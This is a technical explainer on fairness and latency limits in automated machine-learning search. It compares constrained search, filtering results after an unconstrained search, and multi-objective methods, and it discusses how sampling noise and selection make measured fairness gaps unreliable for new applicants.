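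Each method started from the same five random settings, and the researchers repeated every search ten times. They trained on 70% of the data and used the other 30% to track the error of the best model found so far that met the limit.

FairBO found accurate, fair models sooner than either unconstrained search. On the Adult dataset, it needed to train only a fifth as many models as random search. Perrone and colleagues expected all three methods to find similar models eventually, so FairBO's advantage is mainly speed. Random search can run its trials in parallel because they don't depend on each other, so using five machines could make up the difference in waiting time, but it wouldn't reduce the total computation.

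Ordinary Bayesian optimisation did worse than random search in one run on Adult, where it found no model that met the fairness limit. It had settled on settings that gave accurate but unfair models, because its score did not reward fairness. Random search found fair models in that comparison, though none was more accurate than always giving the same answer. Someone who plans to check afterwards may be better off with a random search than with an efficient search for accuracy, because random search keeps trying settings of every kind.

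Perrone and colleagues got similar results with gradient-boosted trees and neural networks, and with a limit on equal opportunity. FairBO also kept an advantage when they loosened the parity limit to 0.15. But they tuned one kind of model at a time, so the advantage could be larger or smaller in a search over whole pipelines, where the choice of algorithm also affects fairness.

### CAML and its rivals

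Neutatz and colleagues used many more datasets: 39 to test limits on prediction time and five to test limits on equal opportunity. They ran ten five-minute searches per dataset. To choose the limits, they first evaluated random pipelines for a day. They then set five limits, from tightest to loosest, that 2%, 4%, 8%, 16% and 32% of those pipelines met.

They tested CAML in two versions. One always searches the full space of 302 hyperparameters, while the other uses the meta-model to choose a smaller space to suit the dataset and the limits. Their rivals were Auto-Sklearn2 and Spearmint, a tuning tool that weighs expected improvement by the probability of feasibility. These are the average balanced accuracies under limits on prediction time, with the five-minute results without such a limit for comparison:

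| System | 0.79 ms | 0.82 ms | 1.02 ms | 1.46 ms | 3.02 ms | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAML, chosen space | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| CAML, full space | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Auto-Sklearn2 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Spearmint | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

And these are the averages under limits on the equal opportunity difference:

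| System | 0 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.051 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAML, chosen space | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| CAML, full space | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Auto-Sklearn2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Spearmint | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Auto-Sklearn2 also searched under limits in this test. The standard version doesn't support these limits, so Neutatz and colleagues extended it. They gave it the same kind of score as CAML, which puts feasibility before accuracy, and let a model join the final ensemble only if every limit held. Because all the systems in the tables searched under limits, the results show how much constrained searches can differ from each other, but not whether any of them beats a free search with filtering afterwards.

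Neutatz and colleagues do not state how they scored searches that found no feasible pipeline, but they must usually have counted them as zero, because Spearmint could not otherwise have averaged 0.02. Each average therefore combines how often a system found a feasible pipeline with how good that pipeline was. For instance, Auto-Sklearn2's 0.42 at 3.02 ms could mean an accuracy of 0.74 in 57% of searches and no feasible pipeline in the rest. CAML's 0.10 under the strictest fairness limit could come from a score of 0.50 on one of the five datasets and no feasible pipeline on the other four.

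Choosing the search space raised CAML's average by 0.10 to 0.19 under limits on prediction time, compared with 0.07 without a limit. The difference suggests that some of the gain came from adapting the space to the limit, and the rest from having fewer hyperparameters to tune in five minutes. Under fairness limits, choosing the space made little difference except at 0.001, where the average rose from 0.46 to 0.61.

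Even with the feasibility-first score, CAML did slightly worse than Auto-Sklearn2 at the two tightest time limits when it searched the full space. Auto-Sklearn2 has a smaller search space that its developers tuned by hand, and some of its score may come from constant models, which predict quickly.

Spearmint's results are harder to explain. It searched the same space as the full version of CAML and did nearly as well without a limit, but it almost always failed under a limit on prediction time, even though its search took the limit into account. A shortage of feasible pipelines doesn't fully explain this. If 32% of candidates met the loosest limit, ten random trials would all miss it only about 2% of the time. Spearmint may have completed very few trials in five minutes, or far fewer than 32% of its candidates may have been fast enough on these datasets. The full version of CAML is less exposed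 to both problems because it always trains a candidate on a small sample first.

Neutatz and colleagues also tested two pairs of limits, prediction time with pipeline size and training time with equal opportunity. The version of CAML that chooses its search space matched or beat the full version in nearly all of these tests. In 65% of cases, it used a configuration that it had never picked for either limit alone. An engineer who had tuned one search space by hand for speed and another for size might therefore have to start again when both limits apply.

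### How the lead changes as limits loosen

Watanabe and Hutter (2022), in *c-TPE*, measured this more systematically. They used benchmarks that already contained the training results for every setting, so they could choose limits that exactly 10%, 50% or 90% of settings would meet. They tested nine benchmarks with three kinds of limit (runtime, network size, or both), which gave 27 comparisons at each percentage.

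They compared c-TPE, which models the limits, with ordinary TPE, which ignores them. Each search had 200 trials, and they repeated it with 50 random seeds. This is how often each method had the better median result:

| Share of settings that meet each limit | c-TPE better | Ordinary TPE better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 24 | 0 | 3 |
| 90% | 16 | 7 | 4 |

With a budget of 50 trials, the results under the loosest limits were even closer, at 14 wins to 11. These counts don't measure the size of the differences, some of which may be tiny, but they show that a free search can lose consistently even when many settings meet the limit. At the 10% level, 200 random trials would include about 20 settings that met a given limit, and at the 50% level about 100.

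The reason may be that the best settings meet the limits less often than the rest. On one family of image benchmarks, 90% of all networks met the limits, but only 59% of the most accurate 10% did. A search for accuracy on these benchmarks would therefore break the limits far more than 10% of the time.

The design of the constrained search also matters. Watanabe and Hutter's first, simple version of c-TPE multiplied the scores for accuracy and for each limit, and it did worse than random search under limits on both runtime and size. When few of the most accurate settings were feasible, the product had two peaks, one around the accurate settings and one around the feasible ones, and the search spent too little time where the two groups met. The final version avoids this by always including some feasible settings among its examples of good ones. It also gives less weight to a limit that most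 settings meet.

Two other constrained methods, Noisy ECI and HyperMapper 2.0, became less competitive as the limits loosened. At the 90% level, c-TPE beat Noisy ECI in all 27 comparisons and HyperMapper 2.0 in 26, but it beat ordinary TPE, which ignores the limits, in only 16. Under loose limits, a good search that ignored them was therefore probably better than either constrained method.

Nobody seems to have repeated the Home Credit comparison with current AutoML systems. Simões and Correia came close in 2026 by running an accuracy-only search and a fairness-aware one for 30 minutes each, with the same data splits and search space. However, they put fairness into the objective instead of setting a limit on it, and compared the pipelines the two searches returned. The accuracy-only search may have trained fairer pipelines that it didn't return, and filtering its history would have found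 them.

### The case for checking afterwards

Engineers can reuse one unconstrained search for many limits if they store every candidate's predictions and timings. They can then apply a new limit within seconds, or switch to another definition of fairness without training anything. In the Home Credit experiment, each of the ten pairs of limits needed its own constrained search, but a single unconstrained search could have covered all ten.

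FairBO's result on Adult gives a rough idea of when this saves computation. If a random search needs five times as many trials as a constrained one, it would take less computation than running a separate constrained search for each limit when a lender wants to compare more than about five limits.

The engineers can filter the history of a constrained search in the same way, but that history is less useful for limits other than the one used in the search. If the lender searches with a limit of 10 ms and later relaxes it to 50 ms, the history will contain few well-tuned pipelines that take between 10 and 50 ms, because the search did not optimize pipelines that exceeded its limit.

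Changing a trained model can similarly save time. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) compares methods that adjust a trained model's decision thresholds with one that must retrain the model whenever the desired balance between fairness and accuracy changes. Adjusting the thresholds was much faster. It might also bring some pipelines found by an unconstrained search within a fairness limit they narrowly miss, but it wouldn't make a slow pipeline faster.

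Checking afterwards also works with any AutoML tool that keeps its candidates, and nobody has to choose a penalty weight or put milliseconds and approval rates on a common scale. Mistakes are easier to correct too. If the engineers discover that they assigned some applicants to the wrong age group, they can recalculate the gaps from the stored predictions. They would probably have to rerun a constrained search, because the wrong gaps had guided its choice of candidates.

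For some models, retraining on different random splits of the data produces plenty of variety. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) retrained models this way, using the same procedure each time, and picked the one with the smallest difference in selection rates. They tested logistic regression, random forests and gradient-boosted trees on three datasets about income, employment and mortgages. For each combination of model type and dataset, they drew 45 samples of 3,000 rows and trained 5,000 models on each sample.

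The difference in selection rates often varied by about 20 percentage points from one model to another, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. Choosing the fairest model would therefore reduce accuracy only slightly in most cases. The main exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where the fairest model might be about 5% less accurate.

After about 60 models, and in several cases fewer than ten, each further model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. Gains are this small because the 61st random model has a 1 in 61 chance of being fairer than all of the previous 60, and it can at most close the smallest gap so far. If that gap is 3 percentage points, the expected reduction is at most 3 / 61, or about 0.05 percentage points.

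Hays and colleagues turn this reasoning into a rule for when to stop. After training each model, the developer computes an upper bound on the chance that the next one will be an improvement and multiplies it by the largest possible improvement. The developer stops when the product is less than the cost of training another model divided by the value of a one-unit reduction in the gap. The bound remains valid even though the developer looks at the results after every model. In the tests, following the rule generally meant training tens of models more than necessary, and even more with logistic regression and on the mortgage data.

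Each model in this experiment cost about $0.00004 to train, so 200 extra trials would have cost less than a cent, and a search that needs a fifth of the trials saves almost nothing. The saving matters much more when each pipeline takes minutes to train. Hays and colleagues also expect less variation between models trained on the larger datasets that lenders typically have, so random retraining would find fewer unusually fair ones.

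A fairer pipeline may also exist even after random retraining plateaus. If the smallest gap after 60 models is 0.08 and the limit is 0.05, more models from the same procedure are unlikely to help. The engineers need to change the procedure, for example by using different columns or stronger regularisation. A constrained search would try such changes and use the measured gaps to decide which to pursue. However, the stopping rule couldn't be used to show that such a search had run long enough, because it assumes that each model is an independent random draw.

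Finally, the lender has to audit the chosen pipeline whichever way it searched, because the pipeline may have met the limits during the search partly by luck. The audit measures the fairness gap on test data and the prediction time on the machine that will serve applicants. The lender therefore needs code to measure both anyway, and a constrained search is extra work on top of the audit. But an audit can only accept or reject pipelines that the search has found. If every pipeline from an unconstrained search fails, the lender has to search again, and a longer search for accuracy alone may spend the extra hours on more pipelines that fail.

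## Should the limit be fixed in advance, or should the search map the trade-off?

A constrained search needs its limits set before it starts, and it returns one pipeline. If the lender limits the difference in approval rates to 0.05, the result doesn't show how much more accurate a pipeline could be with a limit of 0.06. A multi-objective search instead treats fairness as a second goal and returns a range of compromises for the lender to choose from. A weighted-sum search combines accuracy and fairness into one score and returns the pipeline that scores best.

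### The Pareto front

A pipeline is on the Pareto front if no other one dominates it, that is, beats it on one measure without being worse on another. These are the five pipelines from the lending example:

| Pipeline | AUROC | Difference in approval rates | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.780 | 0.110 | 45 ms |
| B | 0.770 | 0.090 | 18 ms |
| C | 0.760 | 0.060 | 6 ms |
| E | 0.755 | 0.048 | 7 ms |
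| D | 0.740 | 0.040 | 1 ms |

All five are on the front for AUROC and approval rates, but the AUROC lost for a given gain in fairness varies along it. Going from C to E lowers AUROC by 0.005 and narrows the difference in approval rates by 0.012. Going from E to D lowers AUROC by three times as much and narrows the difference by only 0.008. E is close to a "knee", a point where a small improvement on either measure would mean a large loss on the other. Karl and colleagues note that people often choose such points.

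### Why a weighted sum guarantees nothing

Suppose the engineers search for the highest value of AUROC − *w* × gap, where *w* is a weight they choose. The search picks A if *w* is below 0.40, C from there up to about 0.42, E up to about 1.9, and D above that. Raising *w* from 0.39 to 0.45 therefore cuts the lender's gap from 0.11 to 0.048.

B is on the front, but it is never selected. On a chart of AUROC against the gap, B lies just below the straight line from A to C, so A or C scores higher at any weight. Karl and colleagues explain that pipelines on a part of the front that bends inwards like this cannot be found with any choice of weights.

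Researchers disagree about how often fronts have this shape. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021), in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, observe that the front between fairness and performance usually bends outwards, and rely on this when they use a weighted sum. Schmucker, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-objective Asynchronous Successive Halving*, found a front that bends inwards on the Adult census data, where simple weighted sums did poorly. The two groups tuned different models and measured fairness differently, so both could be right.

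Whatever the shape of the front, a weighted sum doesn't cap any single measure, because a large enough gain in accuracy can make up for any gap. With *w* at 0.45, a pipeline with an AUROC of 0.79 and a gap of 0.12 would score 0.736 and beat E, which scores 0.733.

With a weighted score, a small gain in performance can offset a large loss of fairness. Simões and Correia gave performance a weight of 0.8, split equally between two measures, and fairness a weight of 0.2, split equally between three gaps. The true positive rate therefore has a weight of 0.4 and each gap about 0.067. Finding one more of every hundred positive cases makes up for widening any one gap by 0.06, which is more than the lender's limit.

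A weighted sum makes more sense if there is an actual exchange rate between the objectives. Cruz and colleagues give the example of an organisation willing to pay a fixed amount for each false positive it avoids in a disadvantaged group.

### Searching for the whole front

ParEGO, a form of Bayesian optimisation published in 2006, searches for a front by drawing new random weights in each round. It uses the weights to turn each past result into a single score, fits a surrogate to those scores, and trains the candidate with the highest expected improvement. The score depends mainly on the measure with the largest weighted shortfall from the best known value, so ParEGO can find pipelines like B. If a shortfall in AUROC counts three times as much as one in the gap, B's largest weighted shortfall is 0.05, compared with 0.06 for C and 0.07 for A.

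The evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II ranks candidates without using weights. It ranks those on the Pareto front highest, then finds the front among the rest, and repeats until all are ranked. Within each front, it favours candidates far from their neighbours, so that the search covers the whole range of trade-offs. *FairRF* (2026) also uses an evolutionary search, and returns a front for one or more sensitive attributes.

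Schmucker and colleagues combined this kind of ranking with successive halving, which trains many candidates briefly, gives the most promising third more training, and repeats. They tested it on a benchmark of 15,625 image networks, measuring prediction error and prediction time. On two of the three image datasets, the versions that combined the two measures using weights concentrated on very fast networks and neglected slower, more accurate ones. Versions that ranked candidates by dominance covered the front more evenly. On one dataset, plain random search beat two of the three weighted versions.

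### What fairness cost in accuracy

Perrone and colleagues trained random forests with random settings to predict reoffending. They highlight one with an accuracy of 0.69 and a fairness gap of 0.13, and another with an accuracy of 0.67 and a gap of 0.04. The second makes two more wrong predictions per hundred people, but its gap is about 70% smaller. The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it shows what is possible, not what a search would typically find.

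Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*, report averages over 15 runs on each of four datasets. Their method, Fairband, uses successive halving with a weighted sum and adjusts the weight during the search. The weight on accuracy is

$$\alpha = 0.5 + 0.5\,(\bar f - \bar a)$$

where $\bar f$ and $\bar a$ are the average fairness and accuracy of the current batch of models. If these are 0.30 and 0.60, accuracy gets a weight of 0.35 and fairness the remaining 0.65. The table compares Fairband with the same kind of search for performance alone, on test data. Performance is precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) on the first three datasets and the share of fraud caught on the last. A fairness score of 100 means equal rates across groups.

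| Dataset | Performance, without and with fairness | Fairness, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| School funding | 53.4 → 50.0 | 34.7 → 87.3 |
| Adult | 99.4 → 90.1 | 53.3 → 93.9 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 82.6 → 79.2 | 24.1 → 41.6 |
| Bank account fraud | 69.0 → 62.6 | 43.9 → 74.9 |

On average, performance fell by 7.3% (5.6 points) and fairness rose by 92.9% (35.4 points). The percentage rise in fairness is so large partly because fairness started low. The 2021 paper reports an even better trade-off on the bank's fraud data, where models were 111% fairer and caught 6% less fraud.

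These averages don't show how accuracy falls as fairness improves. On Adult, Cruz and colleagues also point out a model that was 44.8% fairer than the most accurate one and only 0.8% less accurate. The models Fairband selected on Adult were 76% fairer but 9.4% less accurate. The first large improvement in fairness therefore probably reduced accuracy very little, and the rest reduced it much more. A lender that saw only Fairband's final pipeline would not know that the more accurate compromise existed.

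Simões and Correia measured the trade-off between performance and fairness when a search can change the whole pipeline, including which rows and columns of the data it uses. They ran five-fold cross-validation 30 times on each of three datasets. They report that performance was 9.4% lower, fairness was 14.5% better and the pipelines used 35.7% less data than in their search for performance alone.

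The exchange may have been worse than that. They describe the first two figures as averages of the percentage changes in individual measures, but the changes they list average 11.5% for performance and 10.5% for fairness. The results also differ widely between datasets:

| Measure | Adult | Credit card | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthews correlation | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.40 → 0.32 | 0.50 → 0.44 |
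| True positive rate | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.37 → 0.26 | 0.48 → 0.39 |
| Gap in positive predictions | 0.45 → 0.43 | 0.49 → 0.34 | 0.41 → 0.29 |

On the credit card data, the fairness-aware pipelines found 26% of the positive cases instead of 37%, and the gap was still 0.34. That is nearly seven times the lender's limit, though these gaps again cover every combination of sensitive attributes. So a weighted sum can greatly reduce accuracy without producing a feasible pipeline.

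Simões and Correia suggest that using less data contributed to the fairness gains. If so, rebalancing the groups was probably not the reason, because the smallest groups made up almost the same share of the selected data as they did of the original data. The fairness-aware search also chose simpler models, such as logistic regression, more often than the search for performance did, which may also have helped. The experiment did not separate the two effects.

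### Does knowing the limit in advance help?

Perrone and colleagues compared FairBO, their constrained search, with ParEGO and a multi-objective method from the Dragonfly library. All three tuned random forests on Adult with the same number of trials. ParEGO and Dragonfly found the better Pareto front overall, but FairBO found better pipelines among those with a fairness gap of at most 0.05, because it concentrated its search there. The paper shows this only in plots, for one dataset and one kind of model, and gives no numbers for the size of the lead.

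Schmucker and colleagues found no such advantage under a looser limit. They tuned neural networks on Adult without a limit, then picked the most accurate one with a gap of at most 0.1. The average error was between 0.164 and 0.167, depending on the method. A search that applied the limit from the start had an average error of 0.167, with a standard deviation of 0.017 between runs, so the differences mean little. This fits the earlier finding that constrained search helps less when limits are loose.

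Mapping a front could also have a "dramatic" carbon footprint on large datasets, according to *Fair and Green Hyperparameter Optimization* (Candelieri, Ponti and Archetti, 2024). The paper's method, FanG-HPO, reduces the computation by estimating accuracy and fairness on subsets of the data. Using subsets is riskier for fairness than for accuracy, because fairness is measured by comparing groups, and a group of 130 people shrinks to about 13 in a tenth of the data.

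### Adding people's objections to the search

*HAMLET4Fairness* (Giovanelli, Pisano and Calegari, 2026) lets data scientists and domain experts shape a multi-objective search through explicit rules. A rule may require a step, forbid one or fix the order of two steps. The software represents rules and possible pipelines as arguments in a graph, where a rule attacks every pipeline that breaks it. ParEGO then searches the remaining pipelines and returns a Pareto front.

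After each round, the software looks for patterns in the results and proposes new rules. In one example, an expert has required pipelines with neural networks to do feature engineering (here, selecting or combining columns) before the step that reduces bias. The search then finds that the reverse order works better for nearest neighbours, and the team extends this finding to all models. The two rules now conflict for neural networks, so the software enforces neither and can try both orders. If another round shows that one order produces models that treat Black women badly, the team can decide which rule takes priority.

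Giovanelli and colleagues tested this on Adult, COMPAS and German credit data. Each setup had an hour, and the versions that learn new rules split it into four 15-minute rounds. They scored each front by its hypervolume, which is larger when the front is closer to the ideal and covers more of the range. On Adult and COMPAS, combining initial rules with rules learned during the search gave the best results. On the credit data, all versions, including one without rules, did about equally well.

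The initial rules helped most in the first ten minutes, which suggests that expert knowledge is most useful when search time is short. However, the test automatically accepted learned rules that passed a threshold, so it didn't measure whether discussion among stakeholders improves the outcome. The rules also only govern how pipelines are built, so someone still has to choose a point on the front.

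### Searching at several limits

Perrone and colleagues argue for a fixed limit when a law or regulation already defines the acceptable range, as the 80% rule does. A lender, for example, has no use for pipelines outside that range, so a search that maps the whole trade-off wastes part of its budget on them. This waste matters most when the budget is small.

Cruz and colleagues object that a fixed limit may be infeasible, and that it hides the other options and their trade-offs. This objection is strongest when the limit is a rough guess. A lender that chose 0.05 because it is a round number would want to know what 0.06 or 0.04 would change.

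The engineers can answer that by running a constrained search at several limits, which Karl and colleagues describe as the ε-constraint method. Each run returns the most accurate pipeline it can find within its limit, and together the results trace part of the front. Unlike a weighted sum, this method can find pipelines on stretches that bend inwards, and every result comes with a cap on the gap. If the lender keeps its 10 ms limit on prediction time, the five pipelines in the example give:

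| Limit on the difference in approval rates | Best pipeline within 10 ms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | D | 0.740 |
| 0.05 | E | 0.755 |
| 0.06 | C | 0.760 |
| 0.12 | C | 0.760 |

Loosening the gap limit from 0.04 to 0.05 raises AUROC by 0.015, and loosening it again to 0.06 adds only 0.005. Loosening it further adds nothing, because A and B are too slow for the time limit. At that point, the lender would gain more from a looser time limit or a faster machine than from accepting a wider gap.

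Four separate one-hour searches take four hours, but the engineers can save some of that time by reusing results. In a method such as FairBO, the surrogates predict accuracy and the gap, neither of which depends on the limit. Every trial from the search at 0.06 can therefore help the search at 0.05. If the limits are close together, a later run may need only a few new trials.

Fixing the time limit also makes the results easier to read, because fronts grow quickly with the number of measures. If the measures were unrelated, about 5 of 100 random pipelines would be on the front with two measures, 14 with three and 28 with four. A website that must answer within 10 ms has little use for a pipeline that takes 18 ms, however accurate, so its engineers can set prediction time as a limit and map only accuracy against fairness.

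## Does a fairness limit met during the search hold for new people?

A fairness limit met during the search often fails to hold for new people unless the validation set is large. Pipeline E in the lending example had a gap of 0.048, just inside the limit of 0.05, but that figure describes only the people in the validation set. Among next month's applicants, the gap could easily be 0.02 or 0.08. Some of the difference is due to chance, which matters most when groups are small. Trying hundreds of pipelines makes the problem worse, because the search tends to select those whose measured gap happens to be lower than their true gap.

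### Chance in a small group

Suppose the lender limits the equal opportunity difference to 0.05. The validation set contains 100 people from each age group who would repay, and the pipeline approves about 80% of them. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} \approx 0.057$$

The typical chance error is therefore larger than the limit. A pipeline with a true gap of 0.08 would pass about 29% of the time, and one with no gap would fail about 38% of the time. Halving the standard error requires four times as many people, so reducing it to 0.01 requires about 3,200 people in each group who would repay.

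Each fairness limit is checked using only the people who enter into its rate. For example, a limit on false positive rates in lending uses only people who would default, and there may be few of them. The same validation set can therefore be large enough to check one limit and far too small to check another.

Chance also widens the measured gap on average, because the gap is an absolute value, so an error in either direction counts as unfairness. With 100 people per group and no true difference, the average measured gap is 0.045 for two groups, 0.09 for five and 0.12 for ten. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that most common measures of differences between groups, including the largest rate minus the smallest, have this upward bias. They point out that in the Adult census data, some combinations of race and gender contain fewer than 50 people and many combinations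 of race and ten-year age band contain only one.

A common way to gauge the uncertainty is the bootstrap, which redraws the validation set at random many times and recomputes the gap each time. Lum and colleagues found that the resulting intervals miss the true value far more often than they should, because redrawing adds a second round of noise to a number that is already too high. They recommend measuring the variance of the rates across groups instead, since its bias has a simple formula:

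$$\text{expected variance} = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

Here $K$ is the number of groups and $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of group $k$'s rate. Subtracting the last term removes the bias, and a second correction accounts for the noise that the bootstrap adds. On the Adult dataset, the usual measures showed significant differences between groups, but the corrected measure did not. A search could limit the corrected variance, although this is harder to explain to a regulator than a limit on a gap.

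### How the search picks out lucky pipelines

Suppose a search has trained 200 pipelines, of which 20 have a true gap of 0.02 and 180 have a true gap of 0.08. With 100 people per group as before, on average about 12 of the fairer pipelines and 52 of the others will have a measured gap below the limit of 0.05. So about four in five of the pipelines that appear to meet the limit actually break it. The search then returns the most accurate of these 64. If the less fair pipelines tend to be more accurate, the one it returns will almost certainly break the limit.

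The pipelines share a validation set, so their errors are correlated. If two pipelines each approve 80% of the people who would repay and disagree about one in ten of them, the correlation between their errors is about 0.69. The averages above stay the same, but the number of lucky passes varies much more from one validation set to another. Most of the 180 less fair pipelines might pass on one set and hardly any on another. The engineers can't tell which kind of set they have by comparing pipelines, because the set makes nearly all of them look fairer than they are, or nearly all of them less fair.

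Researchers have measured the effect of selection mostly for predictive performance. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed tuning runs from seven large benchmark studies. Among runs where tuning had improved test performance by more than 0.001 at some point, about 60% ended with the setting that performed best on test data out of all those that had held the lead. About 10% ended with a setting that did worse on test data than the first settings tried. The problem was almost absent in one benchmark but affected more than half of the runs in two others.

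A fairness gap is usually measured on fewer people than accuracy is, so selecting a pipeline could distort the measured gap more than the measured accuracy. But a constrained search stops rewarding a lower gap once a pipeline meets the limit, so it is less likely to favour pipelines whose gap is low by chance than a search that minimises the gap would be.

### How precise were the gaps in the Home Credit test?

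Liu and colleagues did not report how precisely they measured the fairness gap in the Home Credit test, where constrained search beat filtering after the search. The following rough estimate, which is not theirs, assumes that the five age groups are equally large and default equally often, and that the AUROC is 0.7 in each.

The validation set, a fifth of the 10,000 rows, had about 131 defaulters. Each of the five age groups therefore had about 26 defaulters and 374 people who repaid. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.7 measured on a group like this has a standard error of about 0.06. That is already more than the tightest fairness limit, 0.05, which applies to the gap between the highest and lowest of five such AUROCs.

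A pipeline that ranked applicants equally well in every age group would therefore have an average measured gap of about 0.14. It would meet the 0.05 limit about one time in 40, and the loosest limit, 0.15, about 63% of the time. Most pipelines that met the tightest limit probably did so by luck or because they gave nearly everyone the same score. The experiment still shows that the search can select for a measured quantity, but provides little evidence that the selected pipelines would stay within the limit for new applicants.

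Cross-validation would have helped, because it uses every row for validation once. With five parts, the standard error of each group's average AUROC would fall to about 0.026. But the formula that Liu and colleagues give for cross-validation computes the gap within each part and then averages the five gaps, so chance alone would still produce an average gap of 0.14. Averaging each group's AUROC over the five parts before taking the difference would reduce this to about 0.06. A single split would need about 35 times as much data to bring the standard error in each group down to 0.01.

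### Limits that failed to carry over

*Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) studies limits that apply during the training of a single model. A model that meets such a limit on its training data is likely to break it slightly on new data, because it has adapted to the people in the training data. *OxonFair* (2024) describes an extreme case, a classifier that makes no errors on its training data. Its error rates there are zero for every group, so it trivially satisfies any fairness measure that compares error rates.

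As a remedy, Cotter and colleagues propose using two datasets, one to set the model's parameters and the other to set the weights on the limits. These weights play the same role as the multipliers in ADMM. They prove a bound on how much more the model can violate the limits on new data than on the second dataset. The bound depends on the size of the second dataset and the number of limits, but not on the complexity of the model.

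They compared this with using all the training data for both purposes, over 100 random splits of each dataset. The table shows the average excess over the most badly broken limit and the error rate, both on test data:

| Dataset | Excess, one dataset | Excess, two datasets | Error, one dataset | Error, two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 0.022 | −0.008 | 17.3% | 19.9% |
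| Business matching | 0.073 | 0.072 | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| Adult | 0.011 | 0.005 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| COMPAS | 0.038 | 0.004 | 35.3% | 37.8% |

Using two datasets helped on all but the business data, where Google was predicting whether two descriptions referred to the same business. It also raised the error rate on the other three, perhaps partly because the model's parameters had only half the data to learn from. Cotter and colleagues used larger neural networks than Adult and COMPAS required, so that overfitting would show.

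A pipeline search already separates the data in this way, since it trains on one part and checks the limits on another. However, Cotter and colleagues used the second dataset to set only a few weights. The Home Credit search used its validation set to choose among thousands of combinations of algorithms and tune their settings, which makes it much more likely that a pipeline meets the limits there by chance. The bound doesn't cover that kind of selection.

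In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) report that using separate data did not solve the problem for large networks. They trained a network to find five conditions in chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset and measured the difference in AUROC between men and women. Without a fairness penalty, the average gap on test data was 0.047. With penalties computed on held-out data, it rose to 0.054, 0.062 or 0.091, depending on the penalty. The researchers suspect that the networks overfitted the held-out data.

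The X-ray result is weak evidence for that explanation. The test set had only 234 images. If 30 of the 115 or so images of one sex show a condition, the AUROC for that sex has a standard error of about 0.05, so the smaller increases could easily be chance. The penalties also widened the gap slightly on the held-out data, which had about 45,000 images, from 0.007 to between 0.008 and 0.010, whereas overfitting should have narrowed it there. Cherepanova and colleagues note that the penalties were poor stand-ins for the AUROC gap.

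Their face recognition experiment is more convincing. One training method separated women's faces more strongly. It cut the accuracy gap between men and women from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points on validation photos but widened it from 4.2 to 8.1 points on test photos. The validation photos showed people who also appeared in the training data, while the test photos showed new people. A lender could make the same mistake if some customers applied more than once, so it should keep all of a person's applications on the same side of the split.

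Later work has found both failures and successes. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained networks on COMPAS and found that fairness was worse on test data than on training data, especially when there was little training data. Some fairness methods doubled the difference. Their theoretical bound on it includes the term

$$\frac{1}{n_0 + 2} + \frac{1}{n_1 + 2}$$

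where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the sizes of the two groups. For 1,000 people, this is 0.004 if the groups are equal and 0.011 if one has 900 people and the other 100. The smaller group matters most, so collecting more data about the larger one barely helps.

By contrast, *SPARC* (2024) reports fairness gains that carried over to new data. Its settings were chosen using only validation data, and a tenth of each dataset was kept for testing. On CheXpert, the equalised-odds gap on test data was 0.0015, compared with 0.0114 for ordinary training. On a set of lung cancer images, the gap was 0.0015 on validation data and 0.0017 on test data. So choosing settings on held-out data can be enough for a large network's fairness gains to carry over, at least with this method and these datasets.

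Poor measurement can also make a fairness method look better or worse than it is. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) evaluates adjustments to trained models in eight domains. Among cases with large disparities, it reports five exceptions to its general pattern, each of which reversed when the analysis required a minimum group size or set the decision thresholds on held-out data.

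### Safety margins and confidence bounds

The simplest precaution is a safety margin. The lender could search with a limit of 0.03 or 0.04 to meet 0.05 on new data. A limit of 0.04 would replace pipeline E with D and lower the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.740. A margin also can't make up for a very small validation set. With 100 people per group, a pipeline with a true gap of 0.08 would still pass a limit of 0.03 about 16% of the time.

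The size of the margin should depend on the standard error. For a single pipeline chosen in advance, a margin of 1.645 standard errors keeps the chance of wrongly passing it to at most about 5%. For 200 such pipelines, keeping the chance of any wrong pass at 5% would require a margin of about 3.5 standard errors. With a standard error of 0.01, the search would have to use a limit of 0.015, compared with 0.034 for a single pipeline. It is usually better to reserve some data and test only the winner on it.

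Seldonian methods, which take their name from a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, build this test into the algorithm. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) follows the same pattern, which would work as follows in a pipeline search:

1. Set aside part of the data for a fairness test.
2. Search on the rest, and choose a candidate that seems likely to pass the test.
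3. On the reserved data, compute an upper confidence bound for the candidate's gap.
4. Return the candidate only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, report that the method found no solution.

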